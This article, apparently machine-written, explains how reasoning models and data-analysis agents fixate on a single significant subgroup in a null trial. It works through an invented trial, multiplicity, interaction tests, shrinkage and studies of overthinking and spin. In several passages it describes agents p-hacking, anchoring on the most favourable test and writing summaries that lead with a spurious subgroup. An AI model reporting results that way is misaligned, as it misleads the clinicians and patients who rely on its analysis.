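# Fixation on a Single Significant Subgroup Result in Reasoning Models

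## What the failure is, and why one significant subgroup is weak evidence

Fixation on a single significant subgroup result is an error of inference. A person or computer system finds that the main result of a study or dataset is null or weak, then bases the conclusion on the one subgroup where a difference was statistically significant. Medical statisticians were warning colleagues about this error in the 1980s. Language models now read trials and analyse data, and they can make the same mistake. Research on these models has no settled name for it, so the evidence is scattered across work on overthinking, appraisal of evidence and selective analysis.

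Fixation means basing a conclusion on one favourable sub-analysis while giving the rest of the evidence little or no weight. It happens when the primary analysis gives a null or weak result, a sub-analysis gives a favourable one, and the conclusion follows the sub-analysis. The primary analysis answers the original question using the whole sample, ideally following a plan that predates the data. A sub-analysis is any further analysis that uses part of the sample, another outcome or another statistical model; a subgroup analysis is one kind. The error is in drawing the conclusion from the sub-analysis. It is fine to report that one subgroup looked different if the null result is also given proper weight.

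### An invented trial

Suppose researchers give 1,000 patients a new drug and another 1,000 a placebo, and count heart attacks over the following year. The placebo arm has 200 and the drug arm has 195, a difference of half a percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.78.

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis (here, that the drug does nothing) is true. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. Many people misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey that gave people at psychology departments six false statements about one p-value. None of the 44 students recognised all six as false, and only six of the 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics did.

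The trial's overall result is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from about 3 percentage points of harm to 4 of benefit. The researchers then split the patients into ten age bands, with 100 patients per arm in each. Among those aged 60 to 64, there were 30 heart attacks on placebo and 17 on the drug (p ≈ 0.03).

| Patients | Per arm | Events, placebo | Events, drug | Benefit (points) | Standard error | p |
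|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 195 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.78 |
| Aged 60–64 | 100 | 30 | 17 | 13.0 | 5.9 | 0.03 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 170 | 178 | −0.9 | 1.9 | 0.63 |

A fixated model might write that although the overall effect missed significance, the drug cut heart attacks by 43% in patients aged 60 to 64, and doctors should consider it for them. Each number in that sentence is correct. The model might also suggest a mechanism, since anyone who knows some physiology can think of a reason why the drug would work especially well at that age.

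The raw counts are already somewhat suspicious. If age made no difference, 100 placebo patients would have about 20 heart attacks, but the 100 in this age band had 30. The drug patients had 17, when 19 or 20 would be expected. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the unusually high number of heart attacks in the placebo group, and little of it from the slightly low number in the drug group.

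### Who commits the error

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer or report. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. An agent is a model that can also run code and use tools over many steps. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) describes agents such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code that take a dataset and a question in plain English and return an analysis with model selection, hypothesis tests and a written summary.

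A model can encounter the invented trial as a published paper or as raw data. In the paper, other people have already chosen the ten age bands, and the model only has to weigh their findings. With the raw data, the model chooses the subgroups itself. It can fixate on one result in either setting, but with raw data it also runs the many comparisons that produce a significant result by luck. Rewolinski and colleagues report that agents working with such evidence over-interpret estimates that lack significance and anchor on the most favourable test.

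### Overthinking, p-hacking and spin

Three better-known failures lie close to fixation, and studies of them supply much of the evidence about it.

Overthinking is reasoning that continues past the point where it helps. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) defines it by cutting a reasoning trace after each step, forcing the model to answer from what it has written so far, and finding the first step at which the forced answer is correct. Everything after that step is overthinking, which is merely verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if the model has reasoned its way from the right answer to a wrong one.

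Reasoning models commonly reason for longer than they need to. In a counterfactual analysis of five models, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) came after the model had first reached its final answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy usually rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer.

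Fixation differs from overthinking because it concerns how much weight a conclusion gives to each piece of evidence, not how much the model reasons. A model can fixate in two sentences, or fill forty pages with redundant checks and still correctly report that the drug had no detectable effect. The two coincide when a model reads the primary result, concludes that there is no clear effect, keeps reasoning, reaches the age-band result and changes its mind. Even then, the definition of harmful overthinking fits poorly, because it requires a known correct answer, and the correct reading of a weak study is often a statement about how little anyone can conclude from it.

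P-hacking means choosing among analyses by how significant their results look, whereas fixation is a mistake in interpreting a result afterwards. A model that reads a published trial and fixates on the age band has not p-hacked, since it ran no tests. Conversely, an agent might p-hack by trying six versions of the primary analysis and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. This would involve no subgroup and leave no null primary result for the reader to notice.

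Spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data support. The fault may be only in the writing, since a model's trace could weigh the ten age bands sensibly while its summary leads with the 43%. An evaluator who sees only the summary cannot tell spin from fixation in the reasoning itself.

One agent can do all of this in a single run. It gets p = 0.78 and correctly notes that the drug shows no effect, but then it tests age bands until one is significant. It decides that this band is the real finding and puts it in the first line of the abstract. Which step went wrong matters for preventing the error, because a shorter trace would not prevent spin, and honestly reporting every test would not stop a model from misjudging the results.

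### Ten chances to be lucky

The first reason to distrust the age band is multiplicity, the rise in the chance of a false positive when many tests are run. If the drug does nothing, each band has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05 and a 95% chance of escaping one. No patient belongs to two bands, so the ten tests are independent, and the chance that all ten escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves

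1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

A useless drug therefore has a 40% chance of showing a "significant" effect in at least one age band. Some of those effects will look like harm. The chance of at least one significant apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%.

*Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* includes simulated trials with three patient characteristics that had no bearing on the treatment effect. Each characteristic produced a false positive in about 5% of trials, and at least one of the three did in about 14%, which matches the formula's prediction of 1 − 0.95^3. Real subgroups usually overlap (a man can be diabetic and over 70), which makes the tests dependent and changes the exact figure, but testing more subgroups still raises the chance of a false positive.

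A significant result is even weaker evidence when the subgroup is small. In a band of 100 patients per arm, the two arms must differ by roughly 11 points before p drops below 0.05. If the drug's true benefit in that band were 2 points, the test would detect it only about one time in twenty, and the estimate would then be more than five times too large. About one in six of the significant results would point towards harm. McShane and colleagues note that noisy estimates which reach significance are biased upwards in magnitude and often have the wrong sign. The 13-point benefit in the invented trial is large because, in so small a group, a difference below about 11 points would not have been significant.

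### Gemini and Libra

The classic human warning comes from a trial with a clearly positive result. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Half received aspirin for a month and half a placebo. Over five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 aspirin patients died of vascular causes, against 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo. Aspirin cut the odds of vascular death by 23% (p < 0.00001).

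The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign. For those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared slightly harmful, with a 9% increase in the odds of death (standard deviation 13, not significant). For everyone else, it reduced the odds of death by 28% (standard deviation 5, p below 0.00001). They commented that the overall result for all signs is the best estimate of aspirin's effect under any one sign.

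In ISIS-2 the overall result was positive and chance produced an unfavourable subgroup. The same arithmetic applies when fixation arises in a null trial like the invented one, where the subgroup is favourable.

The analysis that produced the star-sign result also suggested that aspirin did nothing for diabetics or for patients who had already had a heart attack. Nobody has a theory about star signs, but these two results sound medically plausible. The ISIS-2 group noted that the variation they showed was only about as great as that for astrology, and then looked for other evidence. In diabetics, another trial had leaned the opposite way. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin in ISIS-2 itself had reduced further attacks, from 66 among 1,483 patients to 38 among 1,454, which made a complete lack of benefit hard to believe. A plausible explanation did not make these subgroup results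 more reliable than those for Gemini and Libra. Judging them required the other evidence, which a fixated reader leaves out.

### When "significant" sits next to "not significant"

The fixated summary of the invented trial draws an inference from an implicit comparison, and that inference is invalid as it stands. The summary implies that the drug must work differently at ages 60 to 64 because it worked in that group (p = 0.03) and did not work in anyone else (p = 0.63).

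A short demonstration on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, compares two experiments. One estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = 0.012). The other estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is far from significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, barely larger than its standard error of 14.1 (the square root of 10² + 10²), so it could easily be due to chance. A later post on the same blog, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives a more extreme example, in which two identical experiments yield p = 0.2 and p = 0.005. These results are only about 1.1 standard errors of their difference apart, even though most readers would call the first a failure and the second strong evidence.

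The same thing can happen in the invented trial. Suppose that in the neighbouring band, ages 65 to 69, there were 24 heart attacks on placebo and 19 on the drug, a 5-point benefit with p about 0.39. The benefit is then significant in the band ending at 64 but not in this one. The two benefits differ by 8 points with a standard error of 8.3, so the data give no reason to think the drug's effect changes at 65.

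Professionals often make this mistake. Science News' *Love affair with statistics gives science a significant problem* reports that psychologists examined 157 neuroscience papers involving such a comparison and found that 79 compared the significance levels instead of testing the difference. In many of those papers, the conclusion might still have held under the proper calculation. Models learn from a literature in which the mistake is common, though that alone does not prove that they repeat it.

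The remedy is an interaction test, which checks whether the effect in a subgroup differs from the effect in everyone else. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)*, the protocol for a review of subgroup claims, frames the issue as whether chance can explain the apparent difference between subgroups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends the same test. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses and only 42% of those used an interaction test.

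In the invented trial, the benefit is 13.0 points at 60 to 64 and −0.9 points in everyone else, a difference of 13.9 points. Combining the standard errors of the two benefits gives a standard error for the difference of √(5.9² + 1.9²), or about 6.2. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives 2.24, and p is about 0.025.

So the age band passes the interaction test. That test avoids the mistake of comparing two p-values, but it doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. The researchers could have run it on any of ten bands and picked this one because it stood out. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so ten tests turn 0.025 into 0.25. Even if the drug worked identically at every age, a difference this large in at least one of ten bands would not be unusual.

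The Gemini and Libra result also passes a significance test. The gap between a 9% increase and a 28% reduction is 37 points, with a standard deviation of about 14. This gives a rough p-value of 0.008, which would look convincing on its own. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so the expected number of pairs with a p-value this low by chance is about 0.5 (66 × 0.008).

Interaction tests can also miss real differences. If the drug truly worked 5 points better at ages 60 to 64 than at other ages, a trial of this size would find a significant interaction only about one time in eight. A model would therefore be wrong to treat a non-significant interaction as good evidence that a treatment works equally well for everybody.

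### How many looks were there?

A reader can multiply by ten only if they know the researchers ran ten tests. Readers of the published trial might see only the one band the researchers chose to mention. An agent's log would include every test it ran, so the tests seem easy to count.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiplicity can arise even when an analyst runs a single test. Let y be the data, T the test, and φ all the choices that go into it, including which patients to exclude, which outcome to use, and which subgroup to examine. If the analyst fixes φ in advance, the test is T(y; φ) and its p-value has the textbook meaning. An analyst who tries many versions of φ and reports the best is fishing. But an analyst may also look at the data, choose an analysis based on what they see, and run only that one. The test is then T(y; φ(y)), because the choices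 depend on the data. Different data would have led to a different test, and the p-value does not account for the tests that would have been run.

Their illustration is a hypothetical study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. If the pattern appears only in men, a researcher can say it fits the theory because men are more ideological, and if it appears only in women, because women are more sensitive to context. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and an honest researcher can test one of them without noticing the others.

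Gelman and Loken also discuss a published paper that follows the same pattern as fixation. The paper reported no significant overall relation between men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. It did report a stronger relation among men of high socioeconomic status, and it based its conclusions on that interaction. Gelman and Loken object to taking the resulting p-value at face value. They do not accuse the researchers of fishing, and they think it reasonable to look at interactions when the main effect fails to show up, as they have done in their own work.

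A log that shows only one subgroup test doesn't guarantee that the agent made only one comparison. The agent may have printed a table of heart attacks by age, noticed the 30 and the 17, and tested only that row. The effective number of comparisons is then ten, or more if the agent would have checked sex or smoking had age shown nothing. Software might also help. In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica suggested building assistants that track assumptions and multiplicity and interrupt the analyst at the right moment.

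Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would matter little if real differences and samples were large and measurements were precise. It matters in the invented trial because the subgroup is small and any true difference between age bands is probably modest.

### Shrinking the estimate

There is a way to handle the age band that does not depend on counting looks. It starts from a judgement about how much the effects of a treatment like this one usually vary between subgroups. Suppose earlier trials of similar drugs suggest that true subgroup deviations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that a deviation of more than 4 points would be rare. The trial has produced an observed deviation of 13.9 points with a standard error of 6.2. The best estimate combines the two by weighting each according to its precision:

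13.9 × 2² / (2² + 6.2²) = 13.9 × 0.094 ≈ 1.3 points.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It removes more than nine-tenths of the apparent deviation, because a noisy measurement of 13.9 is much more likely to be a small deviation plus luck than a deviation several times larger than any seen before. Adding the remainder to an overall effect near zero gives an estimated benefit of between one and two points for patients aged 60 to 64, compared with the raw figure of 13. The remaining deviation is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so it may well be zero.

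The weakest assumption in this estimate is the standard deviation of 2 points. With 5 points the estimate would be about 5.5, and with 10 points it would be about 10. Someone who believes that the drug acts on a process specific to people in their early sixties could reasonably argue for a larger value. They would need evidence from outside the subgroup, though, because the 13-point result cannot itself justify expecting large deviations.

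The ISIS-2 group recommended the same thing in words. They wrote that there are valid ways to handle an outlying subgroup, but that analysing it on its own is not one of them. Where there is little sign of real variation, they said, the overall result should get more weight than the subgroup's own data. A model that fixates on the subgroup gives that data all the weight.

### Trials that chased a subgroup

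Stroke research supports this argument, because significant subgroup results from null trials have not reliably held up in later trials. Bath, Howard and Hacke (2025), in *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials*, describe five treatments whose first large trial was neutral (it found no significant difference) but contained an apparently promising subgroup. Each time, researchers ran a second trial aimed at patients of that kind. Odds ratios below 1 in the table favour the treatment.

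| Treatment | Promising subgroup | Interaction p | Result in the subgroup | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracetam | Treated within 7 hours | Not reported | p = 0.07 | Stopped early, never published |
| Clomethiazole | Severe stroke | 0.030 | Odds ratio 0.62 | Neutral |
| Surgery for brain haemorrhage | Bleeding near the surface | 0.020 | Odds ratio 0.69 | Neutral |
| Glyceryl trinitrate | Treated within 6 hours | 0.031 | Odds ratio 0.51 | Neutral |
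| Nerinetide | No clot-dissolving drug | 0.033 | Odds ratio 0.85 | Neutral |

Four of the five trials had a significant interaction test, with p-values close to the 0.025 of the invented trial. The number of subgroups is known for three of those four (12, 15 and 11), and none of their interactions would remain significant after correcting for that number. Bath and colleagues point out that the 15 subgroups in the glyceryl trinitrate trial gave about a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Laboratory evidence, a plausible mechanism, a positive pilot trial and a favourable pooled analysis of five earlier trials also supported that treatment, but the second trial, in 1,149 patients, was neutral.

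Five hand-picked examples cannot give a failure rate, and Bath and colleagues do not claim that their review is systematic. They do say that they know of no individual stroke trial in which pursuing a subgroup result this way succeeded. They also report that methodologists disagree about whether to test subgroups in a neutral trial. Some hold that nobody should, because any significant interaction there is probably due to chance. Others reply that a subgroup can supply a hypothesis for the next trial, and that replication will expose the false ones. Bath and colleagues cautiously side with the second group and set conditions for when a subgroup deserves its own trial.

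A subgroup effect can remain plausible after further testing, as with the benefit of surgery for bleeding near the surface of the brain. When researchers pooled the relevant patients from both trials, the benefit was borderline, with an odds ratio of 0.78 and p = 0.05. A more recent trial of a less invasive operation suggested a benefit in haemorrhages of the brain's outer lobes and possible harm in deeper ones, and a follow-on trial is planned. If the subgroup effect proves real, it will have taken several trials beyond the first to establish it.

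## Experiments on whether longer reasoning makes fixation worse

If fixation is a form of overthinking, a model should misread the invented trial more often the longer it reasons, and limiting the length of its reasoning would be an easy remedy. Several groups have varied or measured reasoning length and examined how the models' answers changed, mostly on mathematics, puzzles and questions about images. Longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading details, but the effect depended on the model and the task, and more reasoning helped on many tasks.

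### How the experiments varied length

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse. They call this pattern inverse scaling because developers normally expect accuracy to rise with the computation spent on an answer. They tested nine models from 2025: three Claude models from Anthropic, three of OpenAI's o-series, and three with publicly available weights (DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

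In the controlled version of each experiment, the prompt gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, told it to use them all, and added a keyword ranging from "think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In the natural version, the prompt did not mention a budget. The researchers collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning trace, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

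Both versions have weaknesses. An instruction to spend thousands of tokens on an easy question may suggest that the question has a catch. Without that instruction, a trace may be long because the model was already confused, so its length would be a result of the error rather than its cause. To test whether the instruction mattered, Gema and colleagues also tried telling models that they need not use the whole budget. The Claude models still lost accuracy with longer reasoning when they had to count objects amid irrelevant numbers. When the task was to predict students' grades, longer reasoning worsened the performance of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 less than it had under the original instruction.

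### Counting two objects

The counting task is easy. The prompt says something like "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are, so the answer is always 2. Between the statement and the question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either sentences full of probabilities or snippets of Python code.

With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As its traces got longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the numerical distractors and to about 80% with the code distractors. DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop, from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractors. That drop appeared only in the natural version, so part of it may be because the model writes longer traces when it is confused.

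One published trace shows how this happens. The prompt describes a board game and a video game, gives a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave them as presents, and adds a friend's opinion that the number of games is probably even and no more than 38. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With the largest budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, and finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26. Gema and colleagues saw other traces in which the model considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

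This looks like fixation, since the model had the right reading and abandoned it for a detail that seemed to need explaining. The comparison is limited, though, because the 13% has no bearing on the number of games and a model can safely ignore it. An age band's result has some bearing on whether the drug works at that age, so a good reader has to give it a small weight, which is harder than giving it none.

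The kind of distractor also mattered. When Gema and colleagues inserted remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or what other models would answer, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points. Accuracy also showed no clear decline on school arithmetic problems with easy irrelevant details. The harmful distractors were numbers and code, which look usable in a calculation. A subgroup's p-value looks similarly usable in a question about a trial, so it may distract a model in the same way.

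### Predicting grades

The grades task comes closest to the subgroup case. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict the grade, from 0 to 10, of each of 500 students in a public lifestyle dataset, using information such as hours of study, sleep and exercise. Study time was the best predictor (its correlation with actual grades was 0.73), and sleep and stress were much weaker.

When the prompt contained no example students, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4's predictions depend less on study time and more on sleep and stress. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, exercised for 9, and had a grade of 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In the longest trace, the model described the exercise as "the primary barrier to academic success".

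In this task the model has one reliable signal and several weaker ones, each with a plausible explanation for why it would matter. Lack of sleep sounds as if it should lower grades, just as a drug might plausibly work better at a particular age. With longer reasoning, the model had more room to develop these explanations, and it gave the weaker signals more weight. The counting task offers no such explanation, because the chance that a game is imported could not plausibly change how many games there are.

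However, the model had no results to read and relied on general beliefs about students. When the prompt included the grades of eight or sixteen other students, every model's error fell, and longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse, except for o3-mini. This may not carry over to the invented trial, which also gives the model data, because the misleading signal is part of that data, whereas the example students showed the true pattern.

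In a variant of the task with misleading examples, Gema and colleagues altered the dataset so that study time rose with grades overall (correlation 0.63) but fell with grades inside each subgroup of students (about −0.96), a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Models that saw examples from one subgroup applied its pattern to students it did not fit. Their typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points on other students from that subgroup, but 1.2 to 1.5 points on students from a different one. With examples from a mixture of subgroups, the error was 0.5 to 0.65 points.

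The error stayed about the same between 100 and 20,000 tokens of reasoning, so extra reasoning neither caused nor corrected the overreliance on a subgroup. This overreliance is not quite fixation, because a model that saw only one subgroup had no overall result to neglect.

### Which models got worse

Gema and colleagues also used logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines who sits where and which hobby, sport or drink each person prefers. The table summarises how longer reasoning affected the models on each task.

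| Task | Prompt sets the length | Model sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, numerical distractors | All Claude models worse; o3 and o3-mini steady; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B better | All Claude and open-weight models worse; o3 and o3-mini near-perfect |
| Counting, code distractors | All Claude models and Qwen3-32B worse; o-series better | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 worse; mostly small changes elsewhere |
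| Grades, no examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 worse; Qwen3-32B better | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini worse; others mostly flat or noisy |
| Grades, with examples | Only o3-mini worse | Only o3-mini worse |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini better; others mixed | All nine models worse |

In the logic puzzles, the result depended on whether the models chose how long to reason or were given an explicit budget. When they chose, the longest traces contained a lot of second-guessing and tried one arrangement after another. Gema and colleagues suggest that an explicit budget may discourage this aimless search. Alternatively, the models may have written long traces on attempts where they were already stuck. Either way, the puzzles give little reason to think that length itself causes the harm.

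The results on grades without examples are the most relevant to fixation, but they are mixed. In the controlled version, four models clearly got worse and one improved. All nine models are old, and other models may behave differently.

### Correct answers that later reasoning overturns

The prefix method of Caldarella and colleagues forces a model to answer after every reasoning step. They used it to count cases of harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches the correct answer and then switches to a wrong one. Comparing short traces with long ones cannot show whether this happened in a particular trace.

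Most of their tests used questions about images, such as diagrams and geometry problems. Across five models and six sets of these questions, the share with harmful overthinking ranged from about 4% on science diagrams to 23% on a hard mathematics set. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the largest gain from stopping in time. They also tested two models on text alone, using GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2025 (an American mathematics competition). The figures below are percentages of questions.

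| Model and test | Correct with no reasoning | Correct after full reasoning | Correct at some point | Correct, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

These losses are large, but the method has its own multiplicity problem. On a four-option GPQA question, ten independent random guesses would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10), and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps. Successive answers from one trace are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but some of the "lost" answers were probably lucky guesses.

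Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but they found more harmful overthinking when the model had to write its own answer (24%, against 11% for multiple choice). The AIME results support them, because answers there are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a guess is almost never right. The 33% is imprecise because the competition has only 30 questions, but lucky guesses cannot explain much of it.

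To classify the errors, another language model compared the last point at which the answer was correct with the final text in 4,842 harmful traces from the image questions. Misreadings of the image and logical errors dominated, and calculation errors were never the most common kind. The logical errors included changes of answer that no new evidence justified. Fixation would involve this type of error, although the labels came from one model's judgement of another model's trace.

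Caldarella and colleagues tried ending a trace once its answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Stopping after two unchanged steps shortened traces further and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. Stopping at the right step would have helped a great deal, but finding that step requires the answer key.

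### Why extra reasoning might go wrong

A model may keep reasoning because its result contradicts an early guess, which Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) call an internal bias. In *The First Impression Problem*, they measured this guess by having models answer 64 times without reasoning, and compared those answers with the one the model reached after reasoning. On letter-counting, logic and mathematics questions, traces were 21 to 43% longer in the half of cases where the guess and the reasoned answer disagreed more. The models took about as long to reach a first answer in both halves, so harder questions do not seem to explain the difference.

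Two interventions on a smaller model suggest that the guess causes the extra reasoning. Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the trace contained a first answer, which cut the reasoning that normally followed by a third to a half. Accuracy fell slightly on letter-counting but rose from 36.7% to 46.7% on AIME 2025 (three more questions out of 30).

They then trained the model on false statements about questions it had been guessing correctly. Its traces grew from 356 to 455 tokens and its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%, compared with a control that had learned unrelated false statements. Training it on true statements about questions it had been guessing wrongly shortened its traces and raised its accuracy.

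In the invented trial, a model that expects the drug to work would find the null result surprising and keep looking. It would then be likely to stop at the age band, because that result agrees with its guess. The experiments support only the first step, that a model keeps reasoning when a result contradicts its guess. Much of the extra reasoning that Dang and colleagues observed was redundant and ended at the same answer, and they restrict their claims to tasks with definite answers.

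Rumination is another possibility. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 persistently returns to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, which hinders it from exploring others. A model ruminating on the trial might recalculate the 43% reduction several times without checking how many age bands the researchers tested. But it could just as easily ruminate on the null result, so rumination explains why a model stays with a framing but not why it chose the subgroup.

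The board-game trace suggests that a model may be unable to drop an irrelevant thought. Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, a tendency the researchers consider desirable in general. In a trial report with ten age bands, the same tendency would lead a model to treat the one unusual band as something its answer has to explain.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports that when a question lacks the information needed to answer it, models often notice this early, then get stuck in loops of doubting themselves and guessing what the user meant. It also reports that reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produces most reasoning models, makes them less likely to decline to answer, even when a question has no answer. A null trial is similar because the right response is often that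 the data cannot settle the matter, and a significant subgroup gives the model something more definite to say. This could plausibly cause fixation, but the research in the survey concerns unanswerable questions in general, not trials.

### The case for underthinking

The rival explanation is that fixation comes from underthinking, in which the model stops reasoning too early. It reads p = 0.03 and writes the recommendation without weighing the age band against the other 900 patients per arm. Rejecting the subgroup properly takes more reasoning than accepting it, because the model has to test the interaction, allow for ten comparisons and consider how much drug effects usually vary with age.

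A model can also underthink in a long trace. The survey describes models that generate many candidate solutions without following the promising ones far enough, and others that spend too much effort on simple problems and too little on complex ones. A model could write several pages on possible biological mechanisms and never compare people in the age band with everyone else, so the length of a trace is a poor measure of whether the model thought enough about the evidence.

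Plenty of evidence shows that more reasoning helps on difficult questions. In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, full reasoning raised Qwen3's GPQA score from 37.0% to 55.8% and more than tripled InternS1's score on AIME 2025, even though both models also lost many correct answers. A training method that Dang and colleagues used to shorten traces improved accuracy on letter-counting from 73.4% to 78.9% but reduced it on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 50.0%.

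Longer reasoning did no harm on one task that is close to statistical judgement. Gema and colleagues gave three models an older set of tasks, one of which asks whether a bet was a good idea given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Most of the models were nearly perfect at every reasoning length. A lucky win on a bad bet is a bit like a significant result in a null trial, since a reader may be tempted in both cases to trust a favourable outcome. However, the betting question states the odds, while a model reading a trial often has to work out for itself how easily chance could have produced the result.

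### What a larger budget should do

These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if researchers gave a model the full results of the invented trial, including all ten age bands, and repeated the test with increasing reasoning budgets.

| Explanation | Effect of a larger budget | What the trace should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with an early guess | More fixation if the model expected the drug to work, little otherwise | A correct reading of the null result, then a renewed search |
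| Rumination | Little change once the model has settled on a framing | The same calculation or argument several times |
| Pursuit of a distracting detail | More fixation, especially when the report lists many subgroups | Repeated returns to the unusual age band |
| Underthinking | Less fixation | No interaction test or allowance for ten comparisons before the conclusion |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. With 200 tokens, it might accept the age band because it has no room to check it. With 2,000, it might do the checks and reject the age band, and with 20,000 it might reason its way back to accepting it. This would match the common pattern in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. A comparison of only two token budgets could then support either overthinking or underthinking, depending on which two the researchers picked.

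The prefix method would help to separate them. After each step, researchers could ask the model whether the trial justifies recommending the drug to patients aged 60 to 64. If the answer is no after the overall result and yes at the end, later reasoning has overturned a sound judgement. If the answer is yes as soon as the age band appears and stays yes, a shorter trace would not have helped.

### From puzzles to evidence

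It is uncertain how far these findings apply to interpreting trials. Caldarella and colleagues limit their conclusions to questions whose answers a program can check, whereas a conclusion about a trial is usually a matter of degree. The model should adjust its conclusion slightly when it reads the age-band result, so not every change of mind after the primary analysis is harmful.

The findings most likely to carry over to subgroup results are those that don't depend on a puzzle's format. Models can state a correct reading and later abandon it without new evidence, and in the grades task several gave more weight to plausible but weaker signals as they reasoned for longer. However, example data removed this shift in weighting for eight of the nine models, and early stopping failed to keep models from losing correct answers, so developers have little reason to expect shorter traces to prevent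 fixation. The next section covers a comparison of thinking and non-thinking models on biological evidence, which is closer to the material in a trial report.

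## Experiments in which models judge results reported by others

A model that reads a finished trial report depends on the people who wrote it, and they often want a null trial to look better than it was. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found spin in 47 to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, and attributes the range to differences between medical fields. The conclusion a model reads may therefore already rest on a favourable subgroup, and the model can either repeat that conclusion or go back to the primary result.

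### Two versions of the same null trial

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much spin changes a model's opinion of a treatment. It used abstracts from 30 cancer trials in which no primary outcome reached significance, but the abstracts overstated the treatment's benefit. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues collected these abstracts for a 2014 study of human readers and wrote a neutral version of each, within 25 words of the original's length. Both versions use names such as "treatment A" and "comparator B", so readers cannot rely on what they know about a drug.

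Yun and colleagues gave both versions to 22 models and asked how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to small models trained on biomedical text, and none was a reasoning model. On average, they rated the treatment 3.38 points higher after reading the spun version, compared with 0.71 points higher for the clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study. Every model had a larger gap than the human experts, from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B.

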